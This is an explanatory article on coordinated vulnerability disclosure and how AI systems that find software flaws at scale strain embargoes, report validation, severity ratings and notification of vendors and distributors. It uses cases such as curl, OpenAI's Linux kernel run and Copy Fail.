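# Coordinated disclosure of software vulnerabilities found by AI, and whether vendors need the findings before a model is widely released

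## What coordinated disclosure is, and what changed when AI began finding vulnerabilities

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means privately telling the people who can fix a security flaw about it, then publishing the details after a fix or on an agreed or announced date. Software companies, volunteer programmers, independent researchers and government agencies take part. The practice developed when finding a serious flaw usually took an expert days or weeks. AI systems now find flaws faster than the people responsible for the software can repair them.

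### Terms and participants

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit, according to *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and partner agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. An exploit is a program or crafted input that uses the weakness, for instance to crash a machine or take control of it. A patch is a code change that removes the weakness. Many vulnerabilities never get a working exploit because they are too difficult to exploit, so a report of a vulnerability does not by itself show how much danger users are in.

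A zero-day is a vulnerability with no available fix, while an n-day is one whose fix is public but not yet installed everywhere. N-days are dangerous because an attacker can compare the old code with the patched code and work out what was wrong.

During an embargo, only selected parties know about a vulnerability. When the embargo ends, the vendor normally publishes an advisory telling users which versions have the flaw, how serious it is and what to do. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record lists the flaw in a public catalogue under a number that everyone can use to refer to it. Vendors sometimes publish neither and include the fix in a routine update. CISA and its partners advise against such silent fixes because users are far less likely to install an update when nobody has told them why they need it.

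The finder discovers the flaw, and the vendor, or the maintainer of an open-source project, has to repair it. Downstream companies and projects ship or run the same code inside their own products, and users must install the update. A coordinator can carry messages between these parties when there are many of them or when they have stopped talking. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work since 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. One organisation often holds several roles, as when a cloud provider both writes and runs software. Every decision in the process depends partly on a guess about what attackers know.

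In *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, CERT/CC reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to two questions that participants keep asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? The process ends when they have nothing more to do and nobody else to tell.

### One disclosure, with dates

The handling of a flaw in curl in autumn 2023 followed the usual steps, though faster than many vendors manage. curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. It can send traffic through an intermediary server (a SOCKS5 proxy) and leave the proxy to look up the site's address. The proxy accepts site names of up to 255 bytes. When a name was longer, curl was meant to look up the address itself, but on a slow connection it failed to retain that choice and copied the long name into a block of memory that could be too small for it.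 The owner of a malicious website could use this to overwrite neighbouring memory.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, wrote the faulty code himself in February 2020. He wrote in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) that the flaw went undiscovered for 1,315 days in software with over twenty billion installations. The project regularly ran programs that inspect code for errors, but none had flagged it.

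On Saturday 30 September 2023, contributor Jay Satiro reported the flaw privately. Most suspected vulnerabilities reported to curl turn out to be nothing much, but the team soon confirmed this one, as Stenberg wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 6 October 2023. Satiro also wrote the patch. On 2 October, Stenberg announced on curl's mailing list, in *Feature window closed* (2023), that a new version would come out on 11 October with at least two security advisories. The next day, according to the project's advisory, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023), the team informed a private mailing list for operating-system distributions so that they could prepare their own updates.

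The public got a warning without details. wolfSSL, which sells support for curl, warned in *Severity HIGH security problem to be announced with curl 8.4.0* that the flaw was probably curl's worst in a long time. It withheld the range of affected versions because anyone who knew the range could have located the fault in curl's public code.

About ten hours before the planned release, one of the vendors on the private list broke the embargo by merging the patch into a public repository. Stenberg explained in *Daniel's week* of 13 October that curl's security team did not bring the release forward because a rushed release might contain mistakes and many users had planned for 06:00 UTC. Writing from a Red Hat address, Migacz (2023) apologised to the project the day after the release in *Apology for Breaking CVE-2023-38545 Embargo*.

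curl 8.4.0 and the advisory came out on 11 October, eleven days after the report. For most users that was not yet the end, since they get curl inside some other product. AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, shipped its fix for version 9 on 17 October, as its security advisory ALSA-2023:5763 (2023) records. Windows users had to wait until 14 November, according to the security company Tenable's *Microsoft's November 2023 Patch Tuesday Addresses 57 CVEs* (2023). Willis (2025), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, calls this kind of delay the "upstream patch gap": a fix exists, but the companies that must pass it on have not yet done so. In the meantime one user wrote to ask for help with 7,737 affected machines, as Stenberg reported in *Daniel's week* of 20 October. The CVE record, in the copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, went up only on 18 October, a week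 after the advisory. In its May 2026 revision it still lists several Siemens industrial devices as affected.

The people who could have harmed users changed as knowledge of the flaw spread:

| Period | Who knew the details | Whom users were exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 to 29 September 2023 | Nobody, as far as the project knew | Anyone who found the flaw independently and kept quiet |
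| 30 September to 2 October 2023 | Satiro and curl's security team | Independent finders |
| 3 October to the evening of 10 October | The distributions as well | Independent finders, now alerted that a serious flaw existed, and anyone to whom a recipient leaked it |
| The last ten hours before release | Anyone who saw the leaked patch | Those readers, while no official release was available |
| From 11 October until each user updated | Everyone | Any attacker able to build an exploit from the patch or the advisory |

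Publication on 11 October protected only the users who could install the fix. Those still waiting for one from Microsoft or another supplier were at greater risk than before, because their software had not changed and attackers now had a description of the fault.

### The dispute over publishing

Satiro found a maintainer who answered quickly and wanted to fix the problem. The long argument over disclosure is mostly about vendors who are slow to answer and don't want to fix the problems reported to them.

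Many vendors wanted finders to report flaws privately and wait for a fix, however long the repair took, because publishing a flaw that has no fix helps attackers at once and gives most users nothing to install. CERT/CC also says that telling the public about a problem without offering a course of action can give attackers an advantage. Vendors know their own products, too, and a rushed patch can break them. But a vendor with no deadline could leave a flaw open for years without its customers ever learning of it.

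Advocates of full disclosure therefore published everything immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. They argued that attackers might already know about the flaw, that users had a right to know what they were running, and that vendors acted only when a problem was embarrassing. Users can also often protect themselves before a patch exists by switching off a feature or disconnecting a machine. The drawback is that attackers who did not know about the flaw can learn of it on the same day as the vendor.

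The curl case supports both sides. Users could have avoided the flaw from the first day by not using one type of proxy setting, a step curl recommended in its advisory, so an early warning would have had some value. But naming the setting would have led attackers to the right function, and Stenberg wrote that when he reread that code, he found it impossible not to see the bug.

The usual compromise is a private report with a deadline. The vendor gets time to write and test a fix, and knows that the details will be published whether or not it uses that time. For several years, Project Zero (2019) attached a notice to each report giving the vendor 90 days to fix the flaw. If a fix reached users sooner, the team published the details 30 days after the fix, which left people time to install it. Other finders negotiate the date case by case. CISA and its partners accept either approach but warn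 that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw themselves and each extra participant could leak it. CERT/CC calls disclosure a "wicked problem" because no formula removes the trade-off.

Waiting weeks or months to publish a flaw rests on some assumptions. One is that finders are few, so a vendor can give each report proper attention. Another is that people develop both fixes and attacks at human speed. If an attacker needs weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, users have weeks to install the patch. A third is that the flaw will stay secret until it is disclosed, usually for months. If an attacker finds the same flaw a week after the report, the rest of a 90-day embargo withholds the details only from people who could have used them to defend themselves.

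### How AI discovery reached its present scale

Automated bug-finding is older than language models. For years researchers have used fuzzers, which feed software millions of malformed inputs and watch for crashes. Two projects showed that language models could also help find bugs. Big Sleep, a joint effort of Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, found an exploitable memory flaw in the database engine SQLite in the autumn of 2024, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source code without human help. At the final in August 2025, the competing systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These results were promising, but the flaws were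 few and the systems that found them had been built by specialists for the purpose.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained to find vulnerabilities. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tested it. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in a paragraph to find a security vulnerability, and let it read the code, run the program and test its guesses. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and worth attention. The researchers looked for previously unknown flaws, partly because a model cannot have memorised those from its training data. The model found such flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including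 one that had been in OpenBSD, which is known for its security, for 27 years. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The same model was also good at writing exploits. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of patched Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities and the details of the rest had to stay private. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its unpublished findings so that it could later show that it had them in April.

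After an analysis with Mythos turned up a single confirmed vulnerability in curl, Stenberg wrote on his blog that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence the model found more advanced problems than earlier AI tools had. He was judging one model on a codebase that other AI tools had already searched. Even so, his project was busier than ever. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he wrote that the poor AI-written reports that had led curl to close its bug bounty had given way to "high quality chaos" around March 2026. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reported that a community effort following the Mythos finding led to a release with fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any curl update. None of the 18 was rated above medium severity, but one had been there since 2001.

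By November 2026 Project Zero had concluded that its own version of the compromise no longer worked. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) disputes each of the old assumptions. Her team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year. She says that several parties, some malicious, are now more likely to discover the same bug. She also says that attackers can work backwards from a patch so quickly that she treats the time from patch to exploit as zero, a model she calls reasonable but imperfect. The team has dropped the 30-day wait after a fix and will shorten its deadline in stages. Project Zero can count the growth in reports itself, but the points about attackers are an experienced team's judgement, and Silvanovich gives no measured rate at which attackers find the same bugs.

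Repair has not kept pace with discovery. Hathaway (2026), in *Responsible Disclosure in the Age of AI*, argues that disclosure must become a coordinated effort among governments, vendors and infrastructure operators, with sustained investment in automated repair. Meanwhile, anyone who finds a flaw must decide how carefully to check it, whom to tell besides the vendor, and how long to wait before publishing. The developer of a model that finds thousands of flaws must also decide, before releasing it, whether giving defenders access to the model is enough or whether vendors must receive the findings first.

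## Checking an AI finding before reporting it

Some of the suspected vulnerabilities that a model finds in code are real, some are safe code that looks dangerous, and some are flaws the project has already fixed. If the finder doesn't sort them before reporting, the maintainer has to. A model can write a convincing report in minutes, but disproving it takes much longer, because the maintainer must follow its reasoning through the code to the step that fails.

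A careful finder reproduces the flaw, checks that an attacker can reach it and that the project would regard it as a security problem, removes duplicates, judges the severity, drafts a fix and asks a person to review the result. The finder also states in the report that an AI system found the flaw. The order can vary, since it makes sense to do quick checks, such as searching for earlier reports, before those that take more work.

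### OpenAI's Linux kernel run

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and controls what every other program may do. Some kernel flaws, called local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, let an attacker with an ordinary account gain the powers of root, the administrator account. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a run in which AI agents validated 948 such vulnerabilities and generated patches for them. OpenAI put the cost at $1.2 million in API fees for using the model.

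*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) describes how the agents worked in stages. Scout agents picked out the parts of the kernel most worth auditing, which narrowed the search to 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (*948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root*, 2026). Analyst agents read those lines and noted suspected flaws. Triage agents tried to reproduce each flaw in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from other systems. Exploit agents then tried to turn the reproduced flaws into working attacks on a kernel with its usual defences switched on. The system also drafted patches for people to review.

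The technology site Radar Digital, in *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), gives a count for each stage:

| Count | What the system had established | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,308 candidates | An agent had read the code and suspected a flaw | Whether the flaw existed |
| 1,724 reproduced | The fault occurred in a running kernel | Whether an attacker could gain administrator rights from it |
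| 1,169 working exploits | An ordinary user could become administrator on the test system | Whether several exploits relied on the same flaw |
| 948 distinct flaws | Each was a separate way to become administrator | Whether the draft patch was right, and whether someone else had reported the flaw |

The 948 and the cost are OpenAI's own headline figures. The others come from press accounts of its technical report. Leong and OpenNET both give 1,724, and Radar Digital gives 2,308. Radar Digital writes only that OpenAI had sent the kernel's maintainers hundreds of reports, along with proposed patches, starting with the most critical. The 948 counts what the system demonstrated, and the number of reports sent may be well below it.

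Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* a cost of roughly $1,280 per vulnerability. According to Radar Digital, an earlier run in July found 166 for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. These sums cover the agents' work from discovery to draft patch, but not the time people spent reviewing it. If each review took two hours (an invented figure), all 948 would take nearly 1,900 hours, about a year of one engineer's work. As the agents get cheaper, human review makes up more of the total cost.

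### Reproducing the fault

Reproducing a finding means making the fault happen in a running copy of the software by following written steps. Until someone has done this, the finding is only a hypothesis. In the kernel run, 584 of the 2,308 candidates, about a quarter, failed at this stage. If OpenAI had sent them all, the kernel's maintainers would have had to work out which ones could not be reproduced.

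In earlier work on the same kernel, in June, OpenAI's model GPT-5.5-Cyber identified hundreds of potential issues, according to the company's *Patch the Planet* (2026). The system automatically produced proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate a flaw, for only 32 of them. The rest may still be real, because some faults appear only when two operations happen in a particular order, or on hardware that a virtual machine doesn't imitate. A finder who still believes a flaw is real after failing to reproduce it can report it, but should tell the maintainer what failed.

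A successful reproduction can also mislead, because the fault may lie in the test setup. During the kernel run, one agent's attempts to exploit a suspected flaw kept ending in a crash. OpenNET reports that the agent traced the crash to QEMU, the separate program simulating the test machine. Someone who checked only for crashes might have blamed the kernel and sent the report to the wrong project.

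The maintainer needs enough detail to repeat the test. Anthropic (2026) tracks its disclosures on a dashboard, and its record of each finding includes the exact version of the code, the location of the fault, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the proof-of-concept file. Without the version, a maintainer who fails to reproduce the fault can't tell whether the finding is wrong or the code has changed.

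### Reachability and the project's threat model

A fault can be real and still be useless to an attacker. The fault is reachable if an attacker can get input to the faulty code in a configuration that people use. Its importance also depends on the project's threat model, which describes whom the project defends against and what it leaves to others. For example, if a server program crashes when its administrator writes a malformed settings file, the crash gives nobody a new power, because the administrator could already switch the program off. Most projects would treat it as an ordinary bug.

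Reports that skip this check are often technically correct, so they take a lot of work to reject. The maintainer has to reproduce the crash and read the code before working out that no outsider could have caused it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a review of Anthropic's disclosures, Garrity (2026) writes that the questions maintainers must answer include whether the component is reachable and whether the flaw falls outside the project's security boundary.

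OpenAI's choice of the Linux kernel as its target made these questions easier to answer. The kernel is supposed to stop ordinary users from becoming administrators, so a working privilege escalation exploit shows that the flaw is reachable and crosses a boundary the project defends. According to Radar Digital, the test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its protections enabled, and OpenAI had not weakened them for the test.

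Whether an exploit works depends on the system's configuration. OpenAI also tried exploits in the locked-down environment of kernelCTF, a Google competition for attacks on the Linux kernel. OpenNET reports that 21 privilege escalation exploits worked there. That is a small share of the 948, but a large number for the competition, where contestants had demonstrated 26 in all of 2026. The other flaws may still be dangerous on a locked-down system, since an exploit written for one configuration may need changes to work in another. But a company that ships a locked-down kernel would want to know about those 21 first.

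Some search methods produce many candidates that need this check. One method used in Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for helping open-source maintainers, is to feed the same input to several programs that implement the same protocol and look for differences in behaviour. A difference may mean that one program has a bug, but the specification may also allow the difference, or the bug may have no effect on security. Only someone who knows the project's guarantees to its users can tell which of these is the case.

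### Removing duplicates

When many agents search the same code, they find the same flaw more than once and describe it differently each time. The usual test for a duplicate is whether one change to the code would fix both reported problems. OpenAI compared the variants among its 1,169 working exploits and the fixes they needed, and found 948 distinct flaws, so nearly one exploit in five was a duplicate. The 1,724 reproduced findings may well include duplicates too.

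Anthropic did not catch some duplicate findings until after it had reported them. Three of the totals on its dashboard, including findings reported to maintainers, were lower in November 2026 than in October. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many reported findings because they turned out to duplicate others of its own. A volunteer who receives a duplicate has to investigate it before finding that the work is already done.

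The project may also know about the flaw already. Garrity found 18 flaws on Anthropic's list that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. A finder can avoid some of these reports by rerunning the reproducer on the newest version of the code just before sending. Public mailing lists and bug trackers are also worth searching. By the end of OpenAI's ten days of running and analysis, 299 of the kernel flaws it found were under public discussion. Only the maintainer can spot an overlap with a report that another finder has sent privately.

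### Judging severity

A maintainer with fifty reports and time for five will start with the ones marked critical, so an inflated severity rating pushes a more dangerous flaw down the queue. Anthropic's dashboard distinguishes three ratings for a finding: the initial rating from its model Claude, the rating from an outside security firm that reviewed the finding, and the maintainer's rating.

Claude and maintainers disagree a good deal about severity. Among findings rated by both, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers called 51.3% high or critical, according to Garrity. He suspects the model made a generic judgement and thinks a prompt written by a severity specialist could produce much better ratings. He also complains that Anthropic doesn't publish the answers behind each score, such as whether an attacker needs an account first, which makes the gap hard to explain.

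Maintainers can be wrong about severity too, and some have reason to play down flaws in their own code. The comparison also covers only findings that a maintainer has rated, typically in a published advisory, so it may not hold for the rest. Still, when nine out of ten findings are rated in the top two categories, the ratings hardly help a maintainer choose among them.

A working exploit is better evidence because it shows what an attacker can achieve, but the severity rating also depends on what the attacker needs beforehand. Exploiting any of OpenAI's 948 findings requires some access to the machine. They are therefore serious on a server that many customers share, but much less urgent on a device that runs only its owner's programs.

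### Drafting a fix and reviewing the report

A draft fix saves the maintainer time and tests the diagnosis. If the finder changes the line that supposedly causes the fault and the fault still occurs, the explanation in the report is probably wrong. A patch that passes this test may still be bad. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that two leading models seldom produced a complete fix without side effects. The finder should offer the patch as a proposal and list the tests it has passed.

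The person who reviews the report has to be able to reject it. In Patch the Planet, the reviewers are engineers at Trail of Bits, a security company. OpenAI writes that these engineers manually reviewed every security issue before sending it to a maintainer. They reproduced the evidence, compared the finding with the project's documentation and threat model, removed duplicates and reassessed the severity. They also wrote patches and submitted them in each project's preferred form. OpenAI's explanation for this work is that the models also produce a high volume of false positives, which can add to backlogs that already overwhelm maintainers. This admission carries some weight because OpenAI has an interest in presenting its models as capable.

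Software did part of the filtering before the engineers' review. For one search, the team extracted the pattern behind each flaw in old CVE records and had a model look for similar mistakes in other projects. Each candidate then had to pass an initial check, two separate judgements on whether it was a false positive, a search for duplicates and a final check before reporting. Only the strongest went to the engineers. This saves their time, but the automated judges are probably prone to some of the same misunderstandings as the model that made the finding, which is a good reason to have a person review it last.

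Patch the Planet also consults maintainers before the search begins, so they can say what help they want and how they prefer to receive reports. In *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), Trail of Bits says it privately reported a group of issues in aiohttp, a Python library for web communication, and that the maintainers fixed them almost immediately. This one case doesn't prove much about other projects, but aiohttp's maintainers had agreed to take part, and the people they dealt with had already checked the findings.

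GitHub and Microsoft also filtered heavily in a pilot called Codename MDASH. According to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), the companies started with thousands of raw findings and, after checking, privately reported 99 to six open-source projects, an average of about 16 per project. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one raw finding in twenty became a report.

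In OpenAI's kernel run, 41% of candidates became demonstrated, distinct vulnerabilities. That rate is eight times the MDASH pilot's, but the two rates don't measure relative accuracy because they cover different stages of checking. OpenAI's figure starts from candidates that an analyst agent had already judged worth noting, and it ends before human review. In MDASH, a raw finding could be dropped because it was false, a duplicate, or too minor to bother a maintainer with. The 99 show how much a project may be spared when someone else sorts the findings.

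Reports differ on how thoroughly people reviewed OpenAI's kernel findings. OpenNET writes that a person checked every exploit and patch. The Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) says only that researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them. That would be enough for maintainers, because they see only the findings OpenAI sends.

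### Labelling the report as AI-found

A label saying that a model wrote a report changes how a maintainer reads it. In the past, detailed and fluent prose usually meant that someone had studied the code for days, and maintainers learned to trust it. A model writes that way whether or not its finding is correct. A maintainer who doesn't know that a model wrote the report may trust it too much because of its wording and spend too long looking for the flaw.

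A finder who labels a report "found with AI" should also say which steps a person carried out and who will answer questions, because the label alone could describe either a guess pasted into an email or a flaw that an engineer spent a day confirming. Anthropic does part of this for severity by keeping Claude's rating separate from the security firm's and the maintainer's. Without that separation, readers could mistake a model's first impression for an expert's judgement.

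Some finders will worry that maintainers will dismiss any report labeled as involving AI, and some maintainers may. Including a reproducer that works on the first attempt is the best way to address this. A finder who hides the model's role will lose more trust if the maintainer finds out later.

### What a true-positive rate measures

Anthropic's published "true positive rate" was 91.4% when Garrity examined it, about five months into Project Glasswing. The rate measures how often the company's checked findings are real, which is easy to mistake for how often a report gives a maintainer a new vulnerability to fix.

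Anthropic defines the true-positive rate as the share of findings confirmed as real among those that an outside security firm has reviewed. Duplicates count as real, as do "won't fix" findings, where the maintainer accepts that the behaviour exists but decides not to change it. For example, firms might review 100 findings, of which 60 are new flaws that the projects go on to fix, 20 are already known, 11 are cases the projects decline to fix, and nine are false. The true-positive rate would be 91%, although only 60 of the findings led to a fix.

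This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model understands code, since a model that finds a known flaw has still read the code correctly. But it is a poor measure of how useful the reports are to maintainers. The rate also leaves out findings that no firm had reviewed, which were the great majority when Garrity wrote. If the firms reviewed the most promising findings first, the unreviewed ones may be worse.

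Garrity, who writes for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, doubts the 91.4%, mainly because Anthropic's public list had more entries marked withdrawn or duplicate (247) than fixed (202). He is right that the list doesn't confirm the rate, but the comparison can't refute it either. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, when the finding duplicates a known issue, or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. A real finding can therefore count towards the 91.4% and still have its entry withdrawn. The number fixed depends on how quickly maintainers work, and they had not yet fixed most of what Anthropic had sent them.

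His other evidence comes from curl, whose maintainers received five findings from Anthropic's Mythos model. Three were false positives, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a vulnerability, so only 20% of the findings were useful to the maintainers.

Bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap, even with only five findings. If each had an independent 91.4% chance of being real, the chance of getting at most one real finding would be about 1 in 4,000. Even if the ordinary bug counts as real, the chance of getting at most two is about 1 in 180. More likely, the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's covers findings that a security firm checked across many projects, whereas curl's covers findings in one project that its own maintainers judged.

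The earlier AI searches of curl's code may also have lowered its rate of real findings. Suppose that a model flags three harmless pieces of code in any project of a certain size. If the project has 30 real flaws that the model can find, 30 of its 33 findings are real, or 91%. If earlier searches have left only one of those flaws, just one of its four findings is real, or 25%. So even an accurate rate measured across many projects may lead the maintainer of well-tested code to expect too many of the findings to be real.

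Maintainers would learn more from the share of reports that described a new vulnerability the project chose to fix, counting only reports on which the project has reached a decision. curl's experience provides this figure for five findings. Anthropic could calculate it for far more as maintainers respond, and the result would show whether the checks before reporting were strict enough.

### What projects did about invalid reports

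curl's answer to invalid reports was to close its bug bounty, under which it had paid for valid ones. A bounty rewards a correct report and usually charges nothing for a wrong one. That worked while writing a plausible report took skill and time. Once a model could write one in a minute, it made sense for someone with no knowledge of the code to send dozens and hope that one would pay. Closing the bounty removes that incentive, but careful researchers lose their payment as well, and people who want only the credit can carry on.

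A project can instead refuse to look at a report that has no working reproducer. This puts the first check back on the finder, who has usually done it already if the flaw is real. But the rule shuts out some honest finders, such as those who have spotted a real fault that is hard to trigger. A model can also write a reproducer that crashes the program by calling an internal function directly with input that no attacker could supply, so the maintainer still has to work out whether the fault is reachable. A stricter rule would require the reproducer to attack the software as an outsider would, through a network connection or an ordinary user account.

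Neither measure does much to reduce the work of handling valid reports, since a project that demands proof must still deal with every report that includes it. curl has since become one of the first participants in Patch the Planet, where Trail of Bits engineers check a finding before it reaches the project.

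## Deciding who is told before the public

A checked report goes first to whoever maintains the code. Others could also use the time before publication, including companies that ship the code or write detection rules, and governments that defend networks. Telling more of them protects more users on the day of publication but also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking the details (an invented figure), the chance of a leak would be about 10% with ten recipients and about 40% with fifty.

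Early notice is also wasted on a recipient who can't act on it. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, which sets out the rules of the main private mailing lists for Linux distributions, tells reporters to consider what reasonable action the recipients could take within the embargo. This is a good test for any recipient. A company that needs six months to update its products gains almost nothing from a week's notice and can still leak the details.

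### Maintainers, coordinators and other vendors

Notifying the maintainer or vendor does the most good because only they can repair the code at its source. The usual risk is that they do nothing. An open-source project can also expose the flaw by repairing it in public before anyone downstream knows that the change matters. In a large project, the finder must also choose the right people to tell. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells reporters to write to the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel. It also tells them to copy in the central security team if, for example, it is their first report or they are writing to no more than two maintainers.

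If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or a national incident response team. A coordinator may have contacts that the finder lacks, and vendors may take its messages more seriously. But involving a coordinator means that one more organisation, often a government agency, knows about the flaw.

A coordinator cannot replace a maintainer who does not respond. In mid-2026 the security company runZero published seven flaws in FatFs, a small library for reading memory cards and disks. Manufacturers build it into security cameras, drones, industrial controllers and hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, reports that the maintainer did not respond, so there was no central fix and every manufacturer had to patch its own copy. No finder could realistically identify all of those manufacturers,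 let alone tell them privately.

According to the same bulletin, the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, launched Akrites in June 2026 to try to fill such gaps. Akrites is a shared security response team for critical open-source projects. Its members also run much of that software, so Akrites will have to decide how much they may learn about vulnerabilities before the public does.

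Sometimes several vendors have the same flaw because they followed the same design. They need to publish together, since the first advisory shows attackers where to look in everyone else's products. Spectre and Meltdown, two related sets of processor flaws that let a program read memory it should not be able to access, led to one of the longest embargoes of this kind. Project Zero told the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and they agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Fixing the flaws required changes to operating systems, browsers, cloud services and the processors' built-in code, so the number of people who knew kept growing. Outsiders noticed odd, hurried changes to the Linux kernel and began to work out the reason. The companies published on 3 January, six days early.

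Seven months was enough time for the largest companies to prepare. But FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December, and many smaller cloud providers and the US government learned from the news. Intel had already told some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, later complained that Intel had briefed Linux distributions separately and forbidden them to talk to one another. Publishing quickly would have been worse, because no user could have repaired a processor alone, but the secrecy left some organizations with only days to prepare or no time at all.

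### Notice to distributors

Early notice can close the upstream patch gap, because it lets distributors have a tested update ready on the day of publication.

When personal contacts determine who gets this notice, major organisations can be left out, as they were with Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw let anyone on the internet read passwords and secret keys from a vulnerable server's memory. A Google engineer found it in March, and Google began fixing its own servers before it told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April. Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver other companies' websites, also had fixes in place before the announcement on 7 April. Yahoo, Amazon and most Linux distributions had no advance warning. By then the Finnish company Codenomicon had found the flaw independently, which gave OpenSSL a reason not to wait for more distributors to prepare.

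The linux-distros list replaces personal contacts with written rules. A reporter first tells the software's developers, then emails the list and proposes a publication date. The embargo may last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers fewer than seven. Members may prepare and test an update, but they may share the details only with people on their team who need them, and may not give customers the fix early. A member who leaks must tell the reporter and the list immediately, then investigate. On the agreed date, the reporter must post to the public oss-security list with enough detail for distributions outside the private list to fix the flaw.

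To join the list, a distribution needs users outside its organisation and a public record of at least a year of releasing fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public. A current list member or a long-standing participant in oss-security must vouch for it, and the public can comment on the application. These criteria exclude a company that maintains its own version of Linux only for internal use, even if millions of people depend on its servers.

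Openwall also publishes a record of every report. The list received 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. The number of flaws was higher, since one message in October covered 24 in curl. Nine embargoes ran for more than 15 days despite the limit, although in at least two of them an advisory or notice had already appeared elsewhere. The longest lasted 58 days, and its reporter had asked for 90. The issue eventually appeared on the public list under the heading "AI slop".

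### Copy Fail

In spring 2026, two local privilege escalation flaws in the Linux kernel, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, became public before most distributors were ready.

The security company Theori found Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, with the help of its own AI tool. UCLA (2026) gives the dates in a warning to its staff and students. Theori reported the flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March, the fix entered the public source code on 1 April, and the flaw received a CVE number on 22 April. Theori published the flaw on 29 April, and attacks were reported within a day. CERT-EU warned in *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026) that the flaw affected every mainstream distribution with a kernel built since 2017.

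The kernel developers had known how serious the vulnerability was. Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, found a statement by Theori's Brian Pak that the company had given the security team a fully working exploit with its report. Pak added that the company had since learned that such details "don’t automatically get forwarded downstream". In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, James (2026) also pointed to a 27 March message on a public kernel list that mentioned the exposure of the page cache, where Linux keeps copies of files in memory. Nobody had told distributors to look there, though they could in principle have spotted the danger from the message.

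Kroah-Hartman suggested that they had received a signal, because Copy Fail was one of the few kernel CVEs his colleagues had given a severity score. In *CVE-2026-31431*, Solar Designer (2026), the pseudonymous programmer who runs the distributors' list, checked how useful that signal was. He found that the kernel's CVE team had scored 168 flaws on the same Saturday, four days before publication. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8. The written reasoning for Copy Fail's score didn't mention that an ordinary user could take over the machine.

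Part of the explanation is that the kernel has one team that fixes security bugs and another that assigns CVEs, and neither has to brief the other. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, wrote that the security team's role ends once a fix is in the main source code, and that it makes no announcements. When asked whether Theori had supplied an exploit, he said he didn't remember, because hundreds or thousands of reports had come in since.

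Theori could have told the distributors itself, since the rules allowed it to write to the linux-distros list once a fix existed. Solar Designer, who runs the list, thought the flaw's severity could have justified special handling even though the fix was already public. He held the researchers partly responsible, but accepted that both the kernel project's instructions and his own list's discouraged them from writing. A month earlier Qualys, an experienced security company, had announced that it would stop notifying linux-distros about kernel flaws because the kernel project's policies and the list's were too hard to reconcile.

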